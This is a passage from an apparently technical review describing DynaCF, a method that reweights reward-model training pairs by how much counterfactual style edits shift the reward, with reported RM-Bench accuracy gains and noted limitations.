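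Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual responses only to measure how much the current reward model depends on style. Fixed rules change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen response. The sensitivity s of a pair is the average change in the reward difference, plus an extra amount if the ranking flips, and the pair's weight in training is

$$w=\max(0.1,\ 1-s).$$

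If an edit shrinks the chosen response's lead from 1.0 to 0.6 without reversing the preference, the pair gets a weight of 0.6. Liu and colleagues point out that a longer chosen response does no harm if the model would still prefer it after such an edit. Their method can therefore keep pairs in which the better response is longer, whereas a marginal penalty would discourage the correlation between length and quality.

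On the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%. The rules may sometimes remove useful information, and they never edit the rejected response. These results, like those for Crome, come from the authors' own tests. Among models trained on the same data, Liu and colleagues compare DynaCF only with ordinary training, so it is unclear whether DynaCF does better than an independence penalty.
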